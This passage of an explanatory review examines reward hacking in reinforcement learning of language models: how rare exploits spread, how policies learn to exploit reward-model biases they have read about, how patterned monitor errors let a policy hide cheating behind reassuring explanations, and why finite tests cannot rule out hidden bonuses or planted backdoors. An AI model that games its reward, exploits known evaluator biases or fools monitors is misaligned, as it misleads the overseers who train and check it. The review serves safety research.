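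Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to hold the missing attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain, but they acknowledge that this is difficult when the missing attributes are many and unknown. The second is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. Each proxy guarantees improvement only near the state for which the person chose it, and only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly between updates. For reward models, the second remedy is an argument for repeating the audit and collecting new preference data during training, instead of relying on one audit beforehand.

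### How long does a rare exploit stay rare?

In practice, a policy learns from the responses it samples, so an exploit that never appears in them earns no reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used GRPO with 256 responses per step, for 400 steps in two of its three environments. At that scale, a feature found in 1 in 1,000 responses would appear about once every four steps and about 100 times in total, even if training never made it more common.

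An experiment by an AI company, Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), tested features of about this rarity. Researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. They trained a separate policy for each word, with 128 responses per step:

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half of responses contain it |
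|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100, and its share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it. The result supports the arithmetic above, although it comes from a company blog and one small model. The starting shares are also rough. They are all multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single response.

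Still rarer patterns can go unexploited for a whole run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a language model judging whether each answer matched the reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The 14 such patterns studied appeared in 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses, or about 1 in 9,200. Control runs that started from a policy with no added examples of the patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

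They therefore added examples of the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data. In the runs where exploitation followed, the exploited pattern had first appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. If the pattern kept appearing at the untrained policy's rate and the judge accepted every instance, reaching even 234 would take more than 8,000 steps. So rarity protects a short run with small batches, but the protection weakens as training gets longer. An audit of the reward model alone can't measure this protection, because it depends on the policy and the amount of training.

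### Which exploit comes first?

Lyu and colleagues found that knowing how often each pattern fools the judge was only half of what they needed to predict which one a policy would exploit first. For each pattern, they multiplied the policy's starting rate by the judge's error rate:

```
exposure = share of the policy's responses with the pattern
           × share of cases in which the judge accepts it
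```

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest judge error rate in only 6. In four further runs with two added patterns, the winning pattern fooled the judge less often than the other (61% against 90% of the time in two runs, 69% against 86% in the other two). It won because it was 3.6 to 5.6 times as common at the start. An auditor who ranked the patterns by the judge's error rate would have fixed the wrong one first.

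Overall accuracy was an even worse guide. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model its developers had trained it from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

The difficulty of the problems also mattered. None of the runs on easy problems led to exploitation, and the way GRPO normalises rewards suggests why. In a group of eight responses, of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response gets a training signal of:

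```
√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )
```

The training signal for an exploit is about 2.5 when it is the only accepted response, but about 0.5 when the judge also accepts five honest answers. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

In several runs, an exploit that fooled the judge more often later replaced the first one. Once the first exploit appears in most responses, another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. An auditor who checks only the early part of training could therefore miss the exploit that dominates at the end.

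Predicting when exploitation starts is harder than predicting which known pattern comes first. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole. A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes reached onset later than one with a lower rate. The order of the problems, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate all changed the onset, which also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

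This is compatible with the result on exposure, which compares patterns within one run, because Deng and colleagues compare different runs. They built a simulator from a few small reference runs. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs of the target recipe were off by 23.5%. The simulator learns from runs in which a detector already recognises the exploit, so it can help developers choose a recipe that delays a known exploit but cannot warn them about an unknown one.

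### Exploits that overlap with good work

Some unwanted features are more common in good responses than in bad ones, so training that rewards good responses can also spread those features. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such features are easier to discover. They built CHERRL, a training environment in which one language model scores responses against written criteria and another adds a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature. Because the two scores are separate, researchers can see when the bonus starts to drive training. They also used CHERRL to evaluate an agent that searches training logs for when hacking began.

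The bonus went to particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise or a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (health questions). Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio with task success | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
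| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. At a ratio of 1, the feature is equally common in both groups. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Within each set of tasks, exploitation began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training for success also reinforces any feature that accompanies success.

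Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. When the researchers changed only the size of the bonus for particular words on HealthBench, the odds ratio varied between 0.79 and 0.91, so small differences in the table mean little. Larger bonuses moved the onset earlier, from step 133 at a bonus of 0.3 to step 70 at 1.0. Part of the pattern could also be due to how common each feature was at the start. The researchers suggest that no hacking emerged for friendly tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench because these features were rare. The late onset of self-praise is the clearest result, since it appears in both sets of tasks.

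If the explanation is right, the exploits that training finds first are also hard to notice, because real quality initially rises with them. The keyword in Hahm and colleagues' study spread for a similar reason, even among reward models that penalised it.

Once the policy has discovered a feature, the feature appears to spread faster if the policy can produce it easily. In every setting but the rigid format, five of the six, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. When asked directly to use the rigid format, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66% of 300 attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Doubling the bonus hardly changed how quickly the format spread. A stronger policy might not have this difficulty, so an exploit that stays minor with a small policy could spread much faster with a larger one trained against the same reward model.

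### Why a few patterned errors can be worse than many random ones

Benchmark accuracy measures how often a monitor is wrong, but not whether its errors have anything in common. Suppose a monitor for cheating misses 10% of cases. If it misses them at random, a policy can't improve its chances of escaping a penalty by changing how it writes the response, and the monitor still penalises 90% of cheating. If it instead misses every case that comes with a reassuring explanation, a policy can learn to add one whenever it cheats. The monitor then catches nothing, although before training it also missed only 10% of cases.

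Wong and colleagues compared simulated monitors that made random errors with realistic monitors in a programming environment. The simulated monitors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, reduced reward hacking and improved performance at least as much as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This suggests that the pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number.

The same reasoning applies to reward models. An auditor could find that two reward models each make mistakes on 0.2% of random pairs. A policy gains little by learning any of the first model's mistakes if they have nothing in common, but it can gain on every prompt if the second model's mistakes all come from the 1-in-1,000 feature. A trained reward model ordinarily gives the same text the same score each time, so its errors are never random in the strict sense of the simulation, and the important difference is how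 widely a policy can reuse each one.

### Exploits that training never rewarded

In the process described so far, a policy must produce an exploit and be rewarded for it before training can make it common. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues show another route in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, including news stories, research abstracts and company memos, that described these errors as real.

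Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. They removed examples in which any of the other 5 could have applied, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalised those 5. The trained model nevertheless exploited them much more often than it had before this stage. Two other splits of 47 and 5 gave similar results.

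The model also exploited errors that were not among the 52. Researchers put several news articles into a prompt, one of which reported that reward models favour a new feature, such as unnecessary code blocks. They then asked the model about a different article. To check that the model wasn't copying any preference it read about, they compared the results with those from articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Before the model learned to exploit the 47 errors, it used the new feature almost equally often in both cases. Afterwards, it used the feature more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models.

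When Marks and colleagues left out the documents and trained the model only to exploit the 47 errors, it exploited the held-out and new errors far less. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn a general tendency to do whatever it has read that reward models favour, but not that ordinary training on a few exploits leads a policy to discover unrelated ones.

This weakens the protection that rarity offers, because a policy may pick up a feature from a description even if the feature is rare in the reference policy's responses. Researchers publish the biases they find in reward models, and those papers could end up in training data. Nobody has shown that policies pick up biases this way in ordinary training, and the experiment made its 52 errors unusually prominent.

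## Can passing a finite list of tests ever prove a reward model safe?

Passing a finite list of tests can prove a reward model safe only if the auditor knows something about how the model scores responses outside the list. Without that knowledge, there is always another reward model that gets the same results on every test but leads to a very different policy.

### Two reward models with the same results

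Take any finite suite and a reward model r that passes it. The suite contains finitely many responses, so there is always a set B of possible responses that appear in none of its tests. Now define a second reward model that adds a bonus of M points to every response in B:

```
r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + M    if y is in B
r′(x,y) = r(x,y)        otherwise
```

Each response in the suite gets the same score from both models, so their win rates, effect sizes and p-values match exactly, and no analysis of the results can distinguish the models. But by the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of a response from B are exp(M/β) times as high under the optimal policy for r′ as under the one for r.

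The table shows how large the bonus has to be when β = 0.2 and r scores all responses to a prompt equally, so the optimal policy under r is the reference policy. The auditor draws 20,000 test responses from the reference policy.

| Share of B in the reference policy's responses | Chance that the tests include a response from B | Bonus that makes B 99% of the optimal policy's responses | Bonus averaged over the reference policy's responses |
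|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | Almost 100% | 2.3 | 0.002 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 3.7 | 0.000004 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 5.1 | 0.000000005 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000002% | 6.4 | 0.000000000006 |

With each row, B becomes a thousand times rarer, but the bonus has to grow by only about 1.4 points. The auditor could add tests that cover B, but the longer list would still be finite and would leave out some other set. Drawing the tests at random would also leave some set untested, although it would let the auditor estimate how common an untested failure could be.

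Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no decision rule based on behavioural test results can separate two hypotheses about a language model when both imply the same distribution of those results, even if they imply completely different behaviour elsewhere.

A reward model can pass every test and still contain a harmful bonus, but the argument for this is no reason to expect one. A policy in ordinary training might also never find a bonus as rare as those in the last two rows.

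### Which assumptions would rule out the second model?

The argument has an unstated premise that the auditor assumes nothing about how the score behaves between tests. People who test other things usually make such assumptions. For example, an engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes doesn't test it again with 30, because a bridge that holds the heavier load will also hold the lighter one.

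For a reward model, the auditor might assume smoothness, meaning that a small change to a response changes the model's error (the score minus the true reward) only slightly. Suppose replacing one token changes the error by at most K points. If the auditor measures an error of size e on one response, the error on any response that differs from it in d tokens is at most e + Kd. Tests spread evenly enough would then limit the error on every response.

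This would take far too many tests. Each of the 10^1000 possible 200-token responses from the earlier example has about 20 million neighbours that differ from it in one token, so it would take at least 5 × 10^992 tests to put every response within one token of a test. Even if the auditor accepted a distance of 100 tokens, half the response, it would take more than 10^440 tests, and the bound on the error would loosen to e + 100K.

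K can't be small for text either. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" can turn good medical advice into dangerous advice, so the true reward has to change sharply between the two versions. If the reward model gives both versions the same score, its error changes just as sharply.

A limit on the reward model's complexity would also help. If the auditor knew that the reward model was one of m possible functions, m − 1 tests would be enough to confirm which one, because the auditor could rule out each alternative with one response that it scores differently from the reward model. A reward model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a finite set of functions, but that set can have as many as 2^128,000,000,000 members.

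Training may favour simple functions, and a bonus for an arbitrary collection of responses may be too complicated to arise by accident. This is a reasonable argument against the strangest choices of B, but it is much weaker against a bonus for something a person could describe in a few words, such as a made-up quotation from a named official. A language model already represents many features of that kind. Turning the argument into a proof would require showing which functions training cannot produce.

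The strongest assumption would be that the auditor knows every feature that affects the score and how the features combine. A short list of tests could then prove the reward model safe, just as short lists of tests can serve as proofs in some robotics problems.

### How closely must a proxy match the true reward?

Any proof of safety also needs a definition of safety. Skalse and colleagues define it as a relation between the proxy and the true reward. Write J_r(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J_t(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

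```
J_r(π) < J_r(π′)    and    J_t(π) > J_t(π′)
```

A proxy reward is unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward. The move may leave the true reward unchanged.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

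Even this better proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The proxy gives the first robot 1 point and the second 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9.

Random policies make the definition so demanding because average reward is linear in a policy's visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the visit counts are just the probabilities of the responses:

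```
J_r(π) = sum over responses y of  π(y|x) · r(x,y)
```

Consider three responses to one prompt:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks all three correctly, so it would pass every pairwise test. But a policy that always writes B has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1, while a policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both. The proxy therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

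Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all slight variations of it. On such a set, if neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy the same value, the pair is unhackable only when both rank all the policies identically. For a single prompt, the proxy must then equal the true reward times a positive constant, plus another constant.

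*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper about agents that plan with inaccurate models of their environment, derives the same theorem in a way that is easier to picture. At any policy, each of the two average rewards rises fastest in some direction. If the two directions differ, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other.

Ignoring unlikely policies does not help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

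An auditor therefore can't use a finite suite to prove that a reward model is unhackable over all policies, because it almost certainly isn't. A hackable reward model can still be harmless to optimise, since hackability requires only that it misranks some pair of policies. In the example with A, B and C, optimising the proxy does no harm because the proxy and true rewards rank the responses in the same order. This means that their covariance can't be negative. The covariance is the rate at which the optimal policy's average true reward changes with 1/β, so that average never falls as the KL penalty weakens.

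Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. They suggest counting a misranked pair of policies only if their true rewards differ by more than some margin. The theorem also may not cover the policies that developers can train. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the policies it can represent need not contain the open set that the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues only partly resolve the case of policy sets without one.

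### What changes with a finite set of policies?

Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite. For example, if the only policies are to always write A, always write B or always write C, a proxy that gives them 3, 2 and 2 points is unhackable, even though the true reward doesn't score B and C equally. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward exists for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts. They gradually change the true reward into its opposite and stop when two policies first become equal in value, which must happen before any two can swap places in the ranking.

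*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a condition in this theorem by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and any proxy that distinguishes the two policies either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses them. The paper describes the omission as minor, and it doesn't affect the theorem about open sets.

The result guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that a particular reward model is one. Developers choosing among 20 finished policies could check a particular reward model by measuring each policy's proxy and true reward and comparing all 190 pairs. Apart from measurement error, passing this finite test would certify the reward model for that one choice, but not for training, which passes through policies that don't exist at the time of the test. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned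 rewards only to produce a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

### How small must the average error be?

Developers could settle for less than a perfect ranking of policies. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked how badly a policy can perform if it is optimal for a reward model with a small average error. They measured performance by regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst:

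```
average error:   E over D of  |r − t| / (range of t)
regret of π:     ( J_t(best) − J_t(π) ) / ( J_t(best) − J_t(worst) )
```

Here t is the true reward and D is the distribution of prompts and responses over which the error is averaged. For a chosen error ε and regret L, D is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

Their first result is positive. If D gives every possible response some probability, a small enough average error guarantees regret below any chosen level. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

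```
ε  <  (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J_t / range of t) · (smallest probability in D) · L
```

The discount factor γ determines how much later steps count. Fluri and colleagues also show that nobody could relax the condition by more than a factor of √2.

Consider a single prompt with 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely under D, and suppose that the developers will tolerate a regret of 0.1. With one prompt, (1 − γ) times the ratio of the ranges equals 1, so the condition becomes:

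```
ε  <  0.001 × 0.1 / √2  ≈  0.00007
```

The average error must be below 0.007% of the reward's range because a rare mistake can cause substantial regret while barely raising the average. For example, if a response's true reward is 10% of the range below the best and the reward model overrates it by slightly more than 10%, the optimal policy for that reward model will always choose it, with a regret of 0.1. Because this mistake affects one response in a thousand, it adds only about 0.01% to the average error.

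A thousand responses is also very few. With 10^1000 possible responses, the least likely has a probability of at most 10^−1000, and the condition requires an average error below 10^−1001, which is too small for any auditor to measure.

### Why a fixed accuracy target isn't enough

In practice, developers choose an error they can achieve, such as 1%. Suppose a policy has high regret, and all the responses it writes make up less than 1% of D. A reward model can give all of these responses the highest possible score and still meet the target, and the harmful policy will then be optimal under that reward model. This is the same problem as the bonus on untested responses, except that here the responses only have to be rare.

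Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that is meant to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, including with a cat emoji in place of every space. That style is so rare in the training data that the reward model could give harmful answers written in it high scores with almost no effect on its average error. The policy could then learn to answer dangerous requests in that style.

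The developers could add examples of the cat style, but that would not be enough if there were many other styles. A hundred styles with no responses in common can't all have more than 1% of the distribution, so at least one will always be rare enough to hide a mistake. Languages, ciphers and spelling tricks could easily provide a hundred styles. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that every possible distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε high-regret policies that never overlap.

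A KL penalty does not remove the problem. If the average error is small enough, the penalised policy is guaranteed to have lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for a fixed error, Fluri and colleagues prove that the reference policy's own responses are an unsafe distribution whenever every prompt has at least one bad response with a low enough probability under that policy. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because a model gives most of its probability to a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

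The penalty fails here because it is finite. If the reference policy writes a response with probability p, a policy that always writes that response incurs a penalty of β·log(1/p). At β = 0.2 and p = 1 in a billion, the penalty is about 4.1 points, and a larger scoring error can outweigh it. A stronger guarantee needs a limit on the size of such errors or a tighter limit on the policy.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model with a small average error leads to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and calls the results only weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't mature enough for high-stakes use. The results are much stronger evidence against treating test-set accuracy as proof of safety, since a proof has to cover the worst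 case.

For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also found the exact condition for safety, a set of linear inequalities that the distribution must satisfy. But the inequalities depend on the true reward, and developers learn a reward model because they can't write the true reward down.

### When a few questions are enough

Passing a finite test can prove alignment under the right assumptions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design a test that would establish, with a few questions, whether a robot's values match a person's. They call a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function.

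The main theorem assumes that the robot acts optimally for its own reward, and that the robot's and the person's rewards are weighted sums of the same k features. The person knows the features and their own weights. To find the robot's weights, the person asks for its reward in at most k situations with suitably different features and solves the resulting equations. The person then checks that, in every situation, the actions they consider best also score highest under the robot's weights.

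The same method would work on a reward model if its score had this form:

```
score = w₁ · correct + w₂ · long + w₃ · flattering
```

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three features, correctness, length and flattery, each of which is either 1 or 0. If a correct answer scores 2.0, a correct and long one 1.9, and a correct and flattering one 2.6, the weights must be 2.0, −0.1 and 0.6. The auditor can then calculate that a wrong answer that is long and flattering scores 0.5, without testing one. If the reward is in fact a weighted sum, no combination of these features can earn a bonus beyond the sum of their weights.

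Brown and colleagues give an even shorter test for a robot on a small island, represented as a grid of coloured cells. The person's reward is +50 for the green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue water cell. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that satisfies the assumptions. One checks that the robot prefers going to the goal to crossing more white cells, and the other that it prefers crossing white cells to crossing water.

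The proof fails if the list of features is incomplete. Suppose the reward model also adds a bonus for made-up quotations, as in the earlier example, but none of the three test answers contains one. The auditor gets the same three weights and wrongly concludes that the scores of all other responses are known. Similarly, a robot with a strong preference for reaching red cells could pass the island test if the island had no red cells.

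An auditor can partly check the assumption by scoring more than k responses and comparing the results with the predictions. A mismatch would prove that a feature is missing or that the features do not simply add up, but a match is weaker evidence, because the extra responses might also lack the missing feature. An unknown exploit is by definition a feature the auditor has not listed, so an auditor looking for unknown exploits can't make the assumption that the proof depends on.

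Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the shared features are their biggest assumption. They say these features can be as complicated as necessary, and could even come from a neural network whose last layer computes the weighted sum. Most reward models have this structure. Their last layer combines a few thousand internal activations, and an auditor with access to the model can read the weights directly. But the auditor would also need to know which activations every possible response produces, and nothing guarantees that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same activations.

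Their experiments also show how much the guarantee depends on what the person can ask. If the person can only observe the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. In a driving simulation, the person's values also had to be inferred from preferences. When a program simulated the person, the best tests classified reward functions with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%.

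Another of their theorems shows that two queries are enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward function, even if the reward is not a weighted sum of known features. But the tester must be able to build any environment, and each query returns the robot's complete optimal policy for that environment. For a language model, a single query would have to reveal the best response to every possible prompt, which is far more than any finite list of prompts could reveal.

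### Faults that somebody has hidden on purpose

Even tests with better coverage may miss a fault that someone has deliberately hidden. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a fault that no efficient test can detect. For some simple kinds of model, this remains true even if the tester can inspect the whole model and its training data, so limiting a model's complexity doesn't always make its faults detectable.

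The result from Goldwasser and colleagues concerns backdoors that an untrusted trainer plants, and it covers classifiers, not reward models in particular. In ordinary training, nobody designs the reward model's mistakes to escape detection, so a search may find them much more easily. The result matters most to developers who use a reward model from a supplier they don't trust. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that such users must assume a backdoor may be present, and they call for more research on ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

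## What happens when the listed biases are removed?

When an audit finds a bias, developers usually try to correct it. Lamparth and colleagues studied how correcting a reward model affects the policy trained afterwards. They found that removing one bias can lead the policy to exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution, and that testing the corrected reward model by itself cannot rule this out.

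### Why a corrected reward model passes its own test

Many corrections estimate how much the score depends on a feature and then subtract that amount. Suppose an auditor has listed K features, φ₁ to φ_K. The reward model's linear reliance on them is the set of weights that best predicts its score, with the smallest average squared error over the audit distribution:

```
r(x,y)  ≈  g₁·φ₁(x,y) + g₂·φ₂(x,y) + … + g_K·φ_K(x,y)

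corrected score:   r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − gᵢ·φᵢ(x,y)
```

For example, an auditor might find a weight of 0.5 for length (in hundreds of tokens), 0.8 for a confident tone and 1.2 for correctness. The correction deducts 0.5 points per 100 tokens. If the auditor repeats the regression on the same responses, the weights are 0, 0.8 and 1.2.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this always happens. Subtracting half a point per 100 tokens lowers the weight on length by exactly 0.5 and leaves the other weights unchanged, because when length is on the list, the best predictor of length is length itself. The corrected model therefore passes this test for length by construction, whatever effect it has on a policy.

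Optimisation can make responses longer even when the score gives length a weight of zero. This happens if the score still rewards confidence and the reference policy's confident responses tend to be long.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward model and one against the corrected version. Both start from the same reference policy and use the same β. The comparison uses the change in average true reward and in the average of every spurious feature except the one the developers corrected. A feature is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

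| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature was partly useful. Longer answers, for instance, sometimes contain more information. Developers can distinguish these causes by optimising a policy at each of several fractions of the correction. If some fraction gives a higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was too strong; otherwise, the correction is removing something useful.

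The outcome can also depend on which responses the auditor used to estimate the weight. In one simulated case, the score falls with length among short responses and rises with length among longer ones. An auditor who tests mostly short responses estimates a weight of −1.4 for length, and the correction raises the true reward by 0.14. With the same reward model and reference policy, an auditor who tests responses of average length estimates a weight of +1.0, and the correction lowers the true reward by 0.10.

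### One reward model, four outcomes

The earlier argument about hidden bonuses used two reward models with the same test results. Lamparth and colleagues prove that one reward model is enough to make an audit inconclusive. They show that there are four reference policies for which every audit result is identical, but the same correction leads to a different outcome for each: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the audit.

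The proof uses three unnamed features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone, while the score is the sum of all three. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated in the audit responses. The correction removes length from the score, leaving confidence plus accuracy.

In the reference policy's responses, however, length can be correlated with the other two features. If the features are normally distributed, removing length from the score has these effects on the optimal policy:

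```
change in average confidence    =  − correlation(length, confidence) / β
change in average true reward   =  − correlation(length, accuracy) / β
```

With β = 0.5, four reference policies give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | Success |
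| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +1.0 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Overcorrection |

In the overcorrection case, the reference policy's longer responses tend to be more accurate, so optimising for length also raised accuracy, and the correction undoes that gain. In the success case, longer responses tend to be less accurate, so removing the reward for length helps. More tests of the reward model can't distinguish the four cases, because the reward model and the correction are the same in all of them.

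The definition of "substitution" used here is broader than the usual meaning of the word, because it counts a change in either direction. Confidence falls in the substitution case, and few developers would call that a new exploit. But if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 1 instead, with the same audit results and the same loss of true reward. The theorem's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the broad definition.

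This limitation depends on the audit responses coming from a different distribution than the reference policy's, as they do in most reward model benchmarks. An auditor who knows β and tests the reference policy's own responses can estimate how the optimised policy will behave by weighting each response in proportion to exp(r′(x,y)/β). The estimate is unreliable if the optimised policy mostly writes responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which is also when rare exploits matter most.

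Benchmark scores can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and policy performance was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

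Tests that only compare rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the optimal policy changes as though the developers had doubled β. Corrections often change the size of the scores, and sometimes increase it. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the corrected scores are typically about 26% larger, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker.

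### What would be enough to tell the outcomes apart?

A second theorem shows that an auditor can identify the outcome by also measuring the optimised policies. The auditor needs one policy optimised against the original reward model, another optimised against the corrected one, the true reward of their responses, and a stated set of spurious features. The changes between the two policies then determine which cell of the outcome table applies.

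The proof is short because the definitions of the outcomes use exactly these measurements. The theorem is mainly useful as a list of what developers have to report. With a finite sample, an auditor can treat a change as zero if it is smaller than about two standard errors. Lamparth and colleagues don't correct for the false alarms that come with testing many features because they consider a missed substitution worse than a false alarm.

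They advise anyone who publishes a correction to:

- run the corrected reward model through best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run
- report the change in true reward, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria
- report the changes in spurious features that the correction didn't target, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy
- report the spread of the scores before and after the correction
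- repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model lineages

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted a length penalty from its score:

```
training reward = r(x,y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,    λ = 0, 4 or 8
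```

At λ = 8, a 200-token response loses 16 points. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting, 12 in all, and compared them with the original model:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
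| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right, and the AUROC of stated confidence measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

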